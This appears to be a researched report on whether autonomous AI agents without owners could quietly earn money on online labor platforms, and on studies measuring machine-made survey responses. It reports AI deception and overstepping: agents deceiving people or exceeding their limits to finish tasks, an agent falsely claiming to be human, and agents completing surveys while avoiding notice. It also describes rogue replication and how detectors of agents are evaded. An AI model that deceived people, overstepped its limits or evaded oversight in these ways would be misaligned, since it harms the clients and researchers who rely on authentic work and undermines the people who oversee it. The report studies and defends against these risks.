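# Could autonomous AI agents quietly earn money through online labor markets?

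## How online labor platforms work and what the question asks

An online labor platform is a website or app that connects clients with people who will do work for pay. It usually also handles the instructions, the finished work and the payment. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted the first international convention on these platforms. According to a legal commentary, *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), the convention covers any entity that uses digital technologies and automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate work. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) lists both employees and the self-employed as covered, and includes in-person work. An AI system cannot deliver food, so the relevant platforms here are those where workers do everything online.

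An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps online without a person approving each one. The question is whether such an agent could find paid work on online labor platforms, collect the money and spend it, without anyone noticing and with no identifiable person or company behind it.

### The platforms and the parties

A microtask platform pays small sums for short tasks such as labelling an image. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), opened in 2005. It paid people "a few cents at a time" for work that computers could not do, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026, so a good deal of the research on machine-made work describes a site that no longer exists. TechSpot (2026) reported that MTurk had been losing ground to newer ventures that focus on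 training AI. Amazon had itself tried to turn MTurk toward AI training in 2018, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026).

AI training is now its own kind of platform work. People write, rate or correct examples for pay, and developers use the results to train models. Survey panels, such as Prolific's, are pools of registered people who answer questionnaires for money. Clients on freelance marketplaces like Upwork and Fiverr hire people for whole projects, such as a website or a translation.

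Clients on these platforms pay for very different things. A researcher who pays for a survey answer needs it to come from a person, so a machine's answer is worthless however sensible it looks. The same is often true of training data. Someone who orders a logo mostly wants a good logo and may have little reason to ask who or what drew it.

A typical job involves four parties. The client posts the job and judges the result, and the worker does the work. The platform matches the two, often holds the client's money until the worker is paid, and takes a fee. A payment firm (a bank, a payment service or a digital wallet) makes the payout, which transfers the worker's earnings from the platform.

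Some newer marketplaces admit agents openly, though the best known, RentAHuman, admits them as clients. It opened in February 2026 and lets software post jobs and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job offers visible there on February 20 and traced 99 of them to software channels rather than the ordinary web page.

Agents can sell things too. A protocol called x402 lets one program pay another for something as small as a single data request, using stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose price follows an ordinary currency, usually the dollar). In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, over 30 days in mid-2026. These totaled about $639,000 across 84,314 sellers, an average of roughly $7.60 each. Entry can be easy. *Infrastructure for the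 Agentic Web* (2026), which examines an agent marketplace called Agentverse, lists the lack of any "Know Your Agent" check among the marketplace's gaps. Agents can therefore already sell services in some places without passing for people, but there is so little money there yet that platforms built for people remain the main concern.

### Who is behind the work

Reports that "AI is working on labor platforms" can describe very different situations. Often, a human worker has used a large language model (LLM) to write some or all of a submission. The client may have good reason to complain, but the worker is an identifiable person with a bank account, and the platform knows whom to suspend.

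It can also mean a person or gang running bots for profit. The bots may fill in surveys or apply for jobs from dozens of accounts at once, possibly under false names. A human still collects the money, decides when to stop, and can go to prison.

An accountable owner is an identifiable person or company that answers for what an agent does and for the money it handles. An agent without one is a different case, because its earnings go back into running it and there is nobody to fine or warn. This could happen if a developer deliberately released the agent as an experiment, if its operator lost interest and left it running, or if it escaped the control of the company that built it.

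This report concerns only the risk from ownerless agents. LLM-assisted submissions and bot operations are useful evidence about that risk because they indicate whether clients accept machine-written work and whether automated accounts can last long enough to cash out. But a bot operator can step in wherever the software fails, and an ownerless agent has no such helper, so a successful bot operation is only limited evidence that an ownerless agent could do the same.

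These situations are hard to tell apart from the outside. RentAHuman records a type for each account that posts a job, and all 99 offers that came through software channels carried the label "human". Mehta and Deshkumar also warn against assuming that such offers come from software acting alone, since a person can use a software channel directly or supervise the agent that does. One account, named "Cursor Agent" after a coding assistant, posted small subtasks in a pattern that fitted software acting alone, but they still could not rule out a human operator. Signs of automation are evidence of how somebody posted a job, but they don't establish who is responsible for it.

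### The chain an agent would have to complete

To live off platform work, an agent would have to do all of the following.

1. Open an account. Platforms write their terms for people. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* bound anyone who used the site, "including by automated means", and had them declare that they had reached a minimum age. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* had separate sections on tax information and identity verification for US residents and for workers elsewhere.
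2. Win work. On a microtask site this could mean little more than picking a task from a list. Elsewhere the client chooses, and a new account has no reviews. The 303 offers on RentAHuman drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per offer.
3. Do the work acceptably, by the client's standard. That standard can be strict or nearly absent. A requester (MTurk's word for a client) had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, and if the requester did nothing the system approved it, as the closure notice from Amazon Mechanical Turk explains.
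4. Collect the payment. Clients do not always pay. Of the 37 RentAHuman offers marked as completed, 35 showed no worker in any of the available places. Mehta and Deshkumar did one small task there as a test, and the client never accepted or paid for it. A cheated person can make a fuss, whereas an agent that does so invites questions about who is complaining.
5. Spend the money on what keeps the agent running, chiefly access to a model and rented computers. The payout has to reach the agent in a form that those suppliers accept.
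6. Keep going, through suspended accounts, changed websites, disputes and the agent's own accumulating mistakes.

If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the rest, an agent would complete all six about 26% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent may lose little from a failed attempt and can use the same account for many jobs. But it shows why success on one step is weak evidence that an agent could complete them all. Researchers who test whether an agent can do freelance work generally supply the account and pay the bills themselves, so their tests leave out most of the steps.

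### Quiet to whom

Each party sees a different part of the activity, so an agent could be invisible to one and obvious to another. The client sees messages and finished work. The platform also sees log-ins, timing and patterns across many accounts. A payment firm sees names and payments but usually not the work they are for. The AI developer sees every request if the agent calls a commercial model over the internet, but nothing if the agent runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). The state sees tax forms and whatever platforms and payment firms report to it.

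Cryptocurrency payments can be public without anyone knowing whose money it is. Jin and colleagues could count individual x402 payments because the records are public, but those records show only which wallets were involved.

How closely anyone examines an account also matters. Routine checks have to process huge numbers of honest workers cheaply, so they are much easier to pass than an investigation by someone who already suspects the account. Here, "quietly" mainly means passing routine checks without prompting an investigation.

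### Why income matters

Running an AI system costs money, which a person or company currently pays. This is a partial safeguard, because whoever pays can stop. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that an agent able to earn money and spend it on computing power would have a way to keep running that no single user controls. The law would also be a weaker deterrent, since the threat of liability works only while there is an owner to hold liable. The agent could use its money to run more copies of itself or, through sites like RentAHuman, to hire people to do things in the physical world.

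This concern predates today's agents. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities. Beth Barnes described the tests as looking for the ability to "autonomously gain resources" and evade human oversight. In 2024 METR analyzed the threat of "rogue replication," in which AI systems outside human control acquire resources and copy themselves.

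For its more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents there could start a "rogue deployment". This means a group of agents that operates on its own without human approval or knowledge. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, so in early 2026 they were better at the kind of work that earns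 money than at hiding that work.

It is unclear how far this finding applies to labor platforms. A company investigating its own agents can read their logs and often their written reasoning, but a platform has access to neither. The companies in the study could also redact information or withdraw without public notice. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of the year.

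The evidence on motive is more reassuring. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power, although it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to finish. Based on this evidence, an agent earning money without an owner seems more likely to have been released by a person than to have left on its own initiative.

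### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels of progress toward such a system.

A Level 1 agent can browse, write code and use online services, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money, so it is easy to shut down. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds, and its expected income covers its running costs (the break-even condition). It still depends on one host or one account, so closing that host or account disables it, however much money it has.

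A Level 3 agent removes this weakness by copying itself. It rents new machines, transfers its keys, instructions and memory, and resumes there. To survive, it has to create working copies faster than defenders can remove them, which the paper writes as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. When platforms change their rules, a Level 4 agent can also change its own strategies, tools and code, test those changes and undo the ones that fail.

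Platform work is relevant to the step from Level 1 to Level 2, but agents don't have to follow that order. An agent running on stolen computing power could copy itself without earning any money, and the rogue deployments METR describes need no income while they run on a company's own machines.

The levels don't track ownership either. The paper describes several arrangements in which the copies might share a wallet with the developer, pay the developer a kind of tax, or keep all the money. It expects the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, because developers want to be paid. In those arrangements a person profits, so the case belongs with the bot operators, at least as long as someone can find that person.

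Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but concede that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They respond to the objection that self-funding is too hard by arguing that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks self-funding is impossible, but it doesn't help a platform estimate how many such agents to expect.

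### Would fraud not pay better?

An agent that is accountable to no one might have little reason to label images for cents. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent optimizing for steady revenue may discover that illicit work such as phishing or spam pays substantially more, and may drift toward it even if its developer meant no harm. They give no figures comparing the two kinds of work, so this is a guess, but it is plausible enough to take seriously.

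Labor still deserves separate study, mainly because the question is about earning money quietly. Fraud victims complain to banks and the police, but a client who receives a decent translation at a fair price has nothing to report. Labor may well earn an agent less than fraud while attracting less attention.

Platform work is also open to more agents than illicit strategies are. Qu and colleagues expect safety training to make illicit strategies less likely, though not to rule them out. A model that refuses to write a phishing email will probably still write a product description, so platform work could sustain an agent whose developer did a reasonable job on safety. People who trace stolen money are also not looking for income that an agent earned honestly and that has no human earner.

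Labor and crime can overlap on these platforms. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30% of the jobs on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. Their own screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers on RentAHuman. An agent that took any available job could end up assisting fraud without leaving the labor platforms.

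## Measuring how much submitted work is already machine-made

Published estimates of machine-made work on survey panels and microtask sites run from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from studies counting different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person who uses an LLM to help with answers, a person who gives an agent the link to a survey and lets it finish, and an agent that works inside a survey panel with no human involved. An ownerless agent would have to be the third kind, but researchers have mostly counted people who use LLMs.

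### Workers who use LLMs

The best-known early estimate dates from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarize a text. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), they used a text classifier and keystroke logs to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used an LLM. Chatbots are especially well suited to summarizing, so the estimate was a poor guide to ordinary surveys. It has held up better for writing tasks. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) puts reported LLM use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third.

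Xu and Malkin wanted a more typical survey, so they wrote one about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people in the United States, 150 on Prolific and 100 on MTurk, all with approval rates above 98%. The basic version took about five minutes and paid $1.25. The survey page recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted, how often they switched to another browser tab, and their IP addresses. Participants knew about the recording.

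Xu and Malkin could not be certain which participants had used an LLM, so they read every response alongside its recorded data and developed rules for identifying suspected use. They flagged anyone who had both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, ignoring snippets of under ten words. They also flagged anyone who had pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted at the end to using AI.

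These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, or 4 people out of 50 and 41 out of 49.

The MTurk figure does not simply measure LLM use by ordinary workers. About 41% of MTurk participants, but nobody on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, so some MTurk participants may have been working together. Across both sites, only 67.4% of the flagged participants correctly answered a multiple-choice question testing whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin tried the question on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all answered it correctly. They suspect that the flagged participants pasted LLM text into the open-ended questions and clicked through the rest without reading. Random clicking may also explain some of the admissions of AI use, which came from 38.8% of MTurk participants and nobody on Prolific.

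Xu and Malkin also tried some remedies. When they disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk participants, they suspected at least 27.5% of using an LLM, but 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. On Prolific, they suspected 2% of participants in a survey twice as long, and none in a survey that asked participants to promise not to use AI. With only 50 people in each group, neither result differs significantly from the original 8%.

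Four people out of fifty is thin evidence, but a larger study found a similar rate. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared keystrokes with final answers for 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed into the page, though some may have had help from another person rather than an LLM.

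*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Prolific. In the pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That is an upper limit, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. In the main study, which blocked copying and pasting and added several bot checks, 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

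### What the chat histories show

All of these methods infer LLM use from traces in the survey. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead examined chatbot records. 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and lists of completed studies. The data covered 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026.

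Workers had messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of those submissions. Sehgal and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to an answer, and it found 7,100 such submissions, or 1% of the total. That share showed no detectable increase over more than three years. The LLM's verdicts matched a human annotator's in 88% of a sample of 100.

The 1% estimate is lower than the 8% or 9% other researchers find partly because the two kinds of study divide by different things. Xu and Malkin report the share of people who used an LLM in one survey with several open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues report the share of all submissions that were assisted, across more than 127,000 studies of every sort, so a worker who gets help once in two hundred studies barely affects their figure. Of their 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had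 done so on 2% or more of their submissions. 21 workers accounted for 64% of all the assisted submissions.

The 1% figure may still be too low. About three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not collect those histories. Someone who cheats constantly may also choose not to share the evidence. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more help from it than the average worker. Only a great deal of hidden use would bring the rate across all submissions up to 8%.

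Asking workers whether they use AI seems to be a bad way to measure how many do. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11.3% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method that conceals individual answers gave 14.2%. But around 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, the same share as among the workers who shared their histories, the true figure for the whole survey would be at least 43%. The workers who shared their histories may not be typical, and people may forget a single question they once put to a chatbot, but the gap between 43% and the survey results is large.

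Payment records matter more than prevalence for judging the risk from agents. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly prohibited AI and the researcher had either approved or rejected the work. All 60 were paid. Client review therefore seems to be a very weak barrier on a survey panel. These records don't quite show that clients would pay for surveys completed entirely by a machine, because 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT, and every account belonged to an established human worker.

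### Agents that take surveys

Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used a browser agent, a program that uses an LLM to click and type on websites. This is only mildly reassuring, because browser agents were not widely available in the summer of 2025 and their rules were designed to detect people copying and pasting.

In February 2026 they tested three commercial browser agents themselves, from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity. Each agent attempted three versions of the survey under three kinds of instruction, ten times each. Claude completed 35 of the 270 total attempts and Perplexity 28, while Gemini refused every time on the grounds that the survey needed authentic human responses. Claude and Perplexity together completed 24 of 60 attempts when told only to fill out the survey, but 9 of 60 when told to do so without being noticed. When the survey itself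 asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed 7 of its 30 attempts.

The agents were also surprisingly honest. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, they answered that an AI had helped.

A platform cannot count on agents to refuse or to answer honestly, because those behaviors come from how commercial developers train their models, and someone who runs a modified open-weight model can remove that training. Agents available now are also much more capable than those of February 2026. In these trials, a researcher handed each agent the survey, so the agents never had to open an account, qualify for a study or collect a payment.

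Two groups have tried to count agents on real platforms, with very different results. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for telling people from agents. They gave the tests to a range of agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as potential AI. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. Five other platforms fell in between.

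Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They used an automated check for agents and six behavioral indicators. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the preprint's original figures: under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk.

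### Why the two counts differ

Both groups agree that MTurk was by far the worst platform, but they disagree about how bad it was and whether the other platforms have a noticeable problem.

The studies' tests detect different behavior. On MTurk, 37% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents failed a single test that examined typing and pasting. A worker could fail it by pasting in a chatbot's answer, without using an agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from people who looked up answers or pasted text, which their in-person participants had little chance to do.

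On Prolific, the typing test caught only 1.5% of respondents. More than half of Prolific's 6% came from adding a question with hidden text, readable by an AI but invisible to a person, that contained an instruction to pick an unlikely answer. An agent reading the page might follow the instruction, but so might a chatbot if a worker copied the whole question into it, including the hidden text. Gordon and colleagues treated workers who use LLMs to improve their answers as a separate problem from agents. Both groups could therefore be roughly right about Prolific if most of the people who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests were workers using chatbots.

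Even the 11–16% that Gordon and colleagues detected on MTurk may not have been AI agents in the modern sense. Andrew Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses showed "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty." When the researchers gave the same survey to LLM agents, the agents outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots, which fill in forms by fixed rules and have troubled online surveys for decades.

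The study also has a conflict of interest, because Prolific funded it and built the detection tool. Two of the seven authors, including Gordon, work at Prolific, and a third used to advise the company. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had caused much of the original alarm by building an AI "synthetic respondent" that passed as human in surveys. He declined an invitation to collaborate, pointed to Prolific's financial stake, and objected that the result is impossible to verify because outsiders cannot examine the tool. Prolific uses the result in its marketing. Bradley (2026), *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter from the company's chief executive, cites the result, promotes the tool, and promises customers double their money back for any response by an agent.

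Both sides complain about secrecy. Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, object that Westwood withheld the code for his synthetic respondent. They add that Westwood and Samuel Frederick, who later audited one platform for AI use, did not publish their survey or explain how they drew their sample. They also think the audit's rate of AI use is too high, because they see no sign that Westwood and Frederick took the routine steps to discourage LLM use.

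The best evidence that Prolific has few agents is the other count, by Zhang and colleagues, who used different tests and have published their data and materials. They too found the lowest failure rate on Prolific. That rate, 6%, did not differ significantly from the 2.4% among people tested in person.

### Bad data from people

Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in an MTurk sample came from humans. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, thinks such estimates are badly wrong. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes his evidence.

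In studies between 2018 and 2023, Litman and colleagues recruited MTurk workers with a history of poor data and showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. The workers gave the Indian name in 96% of cases. Their other answers also had human quirks. They said yes more often than no, as people do when hoping to qualify for more studies, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. Litman's team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, and those who joined were people. The team also found social networks where people shared advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts selling MTurk worker accounts.

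CloudResearch sells access to vetted respondents, so Litman has an interest in this conclusion too, but video interview evidence is hard to dispute. His evidence mostly predates capable agents, so it cannot show that bad data still comes from people today. The same workers can now use an LLM to hide the poor English that used to give them away. Some of the failures on MTurk in 2025 and 2026 may well have come from this trade.

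The market research company Conjointly had a similar experience with its own suppliers. *Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) describes a survey of 200 Americans that included puzzles most people solve and most LLMs get wrong. Because some people fail them too, Conjointly estimated the probability that each respondent was a bot. Starting from the assumption that 5% of respondents were bots, it found 8 who were more likely than not to be bots. Starting from 25%, it found 16. Many of these suspects had rushed through the survey, which is more typical of careless people, and excluding them lowered the estimated share of bots to 2–3% at most. Gasior thinks even this is probably too high, because the suspects used a wide variety of devices and an organized bot operation would be more uniform.

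A similar dispute concerned experiments that measure reaction times. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected that several of their 39 Prolific participants were bots. Human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and tend to be similar from one response to the next. Some participants' times lacked one or more of these features and looked more like random numbers from a simple simulation.

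In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov reanalyzed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. He also argued that building a bot for such a task would not pay. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded the statistical point but kept their warning, supporting it with videos of bots they had created just by prompting, which performed three standard experiments. The videos show that agents could complete such studies, but the team no longer has evidence that any had done so on Prolific.

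### Correcting for false positives

Any test will wrongly flag some people and may miss some agents. If both error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct for them. Let $p$ be the true share of agents, $s$ the share of agents that the test catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of real people it wrongly flags. The flagged share $q$ consists of the agents caught plus the people wrongly flagged:

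$$q = sp + f(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured $f$ at 2.4%. Nearly all the agents they tested without human help failed at least one test, so $s$ could be 100%. If it is, the corrected share is $(0.060 - 0.024)/(1 - 0.024)$, or about 3.7%, for Prolific and about 39.5% for MTurk.

However, $s$ depends on the agent. ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial browser agent, failed only 66.7% of the time when a person assisted it, although Zhang and colleagues say a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered this figure. The last column below shows what the shares would be if every agent were that hard to catch.

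| Platform | Respondents | Failed a test | Corrected, $s$ = 100% | Corrected, $s$ = 66.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |

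The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are. Prolific's 6% is 12 of 200 people, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The false-positive rate represents only 5 people and could plausibly be between 1% and 5%.

A more serious problem is that the 2.4% false-positive rate comes from people who took the survey in front of a research assistant. People at home are freer to paste text, look things up and consult a chatbot, so their rate is probably higher. If it were 6%, the corrected share of agents would be zero on Prolific and would fall only slightly on MTurk, to about 37%. The formula can't separate agents from workers who use chatbots unless the false-positive rate already includes those workers.

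Agents that never fail the tests create the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and after some refinement the tests never caught it. For such an agent $s$ is zero and the formula is useless. If 20% of Prolific's respondents were agents of this kind and another 4.2% were agents that always fail, the tests would still flag 6% of respondents.

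Zhang and colleagues doubt that many such agents are in use, mainly because theirs cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Purpose-built agents also all failed the tests when their designers did not know what the tests were. This is a decent argument for now, but it depends on the tests staying secret and on models staying expensive to run.

A high count is therefore reliable only if the detector has a low false-positive rate. Gordon and colleagues' tool flags hardly anyone on most platforms, so it cannot be wrongly flagging many people there. Its low counts are reliable only if it misses few agents, and outsiders would need access to the tool to check that.

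### Why none of these figures counts ownerless agents

Even if 3.7% is exactly right for Prolific, all of those responses could come from agents and bots that people run for profit, because the tests examine how a survey was answered, not who receives the money. To estimate how many agents have no accountable owner, one would have to multiply the corrected share by the fraction of agents that are ownerless, and none of these studies measured that fraction.

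Ownerless agents probably produce a tiny share of machine-made work. Anyone with a subscription can send a browser agent to a survey, whereas an ownerless agent must first obtain an account and keep it. Rothschild and colleagues point out that platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track respondents' identities, devices and behavior across many surveys. An agent would have to build up a credible history under that scrutiny. They complain that Westwood's work never tested whether an agent could do this, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it either.

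The true share could be higher than the corrected share, which leaves out agents that pass every test. The corrected share is also a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent could operate several accounts and a single account can complete hundreds of surveys a month.

The people and bots behind MTurk's bad responses may have since moved to other platforms. If so, failure rates on those platforms could already be higher than those in the table.

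### Freelance marketplaces and AI training

All of these counts come from survey panels and microtask sites, so they are not reliable estimates for freelance marketplaces. Clients there often care less about who or what did the work, so freelancers have less reason to avoid AI. The share of LLM-assisted work there could easily be many times higher, even with no autonomous agents involved.

AI training is closer to survey work, because developers often want human judgment. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 58 of them to evaluate the output of AI models and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed LLM-generated responses, and the rate was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. Some of those who noticed none may have missed them. These figures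 don't measure the share of submissions that were LLM-generated.

Their detection methods were not very good. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. But the suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than the other participants, with a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six. Only 7 of the 44 said they had withheld payment, and 13 took no action.

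## Testing whether a submission came from an agent

Every test for agents relies on a difference between how people and machines take a survey. People skim, mistype and move the mouse erratically. Agents may show more knowledge than a person would, respond to text that people can't see, or connect from unusual computers. Judging a test requires both the share of agents it catches and its false-positive rate, but many studies report only the share it catches.

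### Attention checks

An attention check is a question with a known right answer, such as one that tells the respondent to select "strongly agree". Researchers designed these checks to catch people who click without reading, and the checks also caught older bots that answered at random. But an LLM processes every word and is good at following instructions, so it will probably pass.

Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in PNAS in November 2025, showed how rarely an agent fails such tests. The study's "synthetic respondent" had one part that operated the survey page and another, an LLM, that chose the answers. For each survey, the LLM received a randomly drawn persona, with details such as age, education and income, and a record of its earlier answers so that it stayed consistent. Westwood mainly used OpenAI's o4-mini and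 repeated some tasks on nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1.

Westwood collected 20 attention checks from published research and gave each one to the agent 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and answered 18 of the 20 checks correctly every time. Westwood had not adjusted the agent's instructions to suit these questions.

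404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, but that figure covers only attention checks. To save time, Westwood had the LLM generate most of the answers directly, without operating a survey page, so there was no typing or mouse movement to examine. He also had no human comparison group. Neither limitation does much to suggest that attention checks would catch an agent, since the LLM would choose much the same answers whatever software entered them.

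In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial browser agent, complete a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It passed every attention check. It also said it was human every time it was asked, although nobody had told it to. The agents that Xu and Malkin tested a year later nearly always said they were AI, so how well a direct question detects an agent depends on the product.

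People fail attention checks quite often. Prolific compared seven detection methods on five agents and 125 of its own participants (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Attention checks caught 32% of the agent runs and wrongly flagged 14% of the people. The checks are still useful for finding careless people.

### Nine agents take the same survey

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the other methods in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. They had already given 3,242 Americans on Prolific a short survey about AI, which asked for five free associations, some ratings and a written explanation of one rating. In January and February 2026 they had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each, with a new age and sex each time. The survey included sixteen pass-or-fail checks and two measures of timing.

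An agent needs a model and a framework, the software that shows the model a web page and carries out its clicks and typing. Three of the agents were fully open. They paired an open-weight model with a free browser extension and ran on a single computer with a high-end graphics card. Two were mixed, pairing a commercial model with the same extension. The other four were closed commercial products.

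The table gives the share of runs in which each agent failed some of the checks, and what each survey cost to run.

| Agent | Type | Hidden checkbox | Best hidden instruction | Pasting | reCAPTCHA v3 | Picture puzzle | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | Open | 60% | 100% | 0% | 8% | 8% | Electricity |
| Ministral 3 | Open | 50% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 8% | Electricity |
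| Qwen 3 Coder | Open | 70% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 43% | Electricity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 23% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0.60 |
| Browser Use | Closed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% | $0.05 |
| Perplexity Comet | Closed | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18% | $0.50 |
| GPT Agent | Closed | 3% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 3% | $0.50 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Closed | 58% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | $1.81 |

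Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all of them. The hidden checkbox came closest, catching about 59% of all runs but only 3% of GPT Agent's.

The best hidden instruction, the paste log and reCAPTCHA work far better in combination, and together would have caught all 360 runs. However, such a combination is easy to find after seeing the results, and a tenth agent might have evaded all three checks. Rilla and colleagues give failure rates only for agents, so the combination's false-positive rate is unknown.

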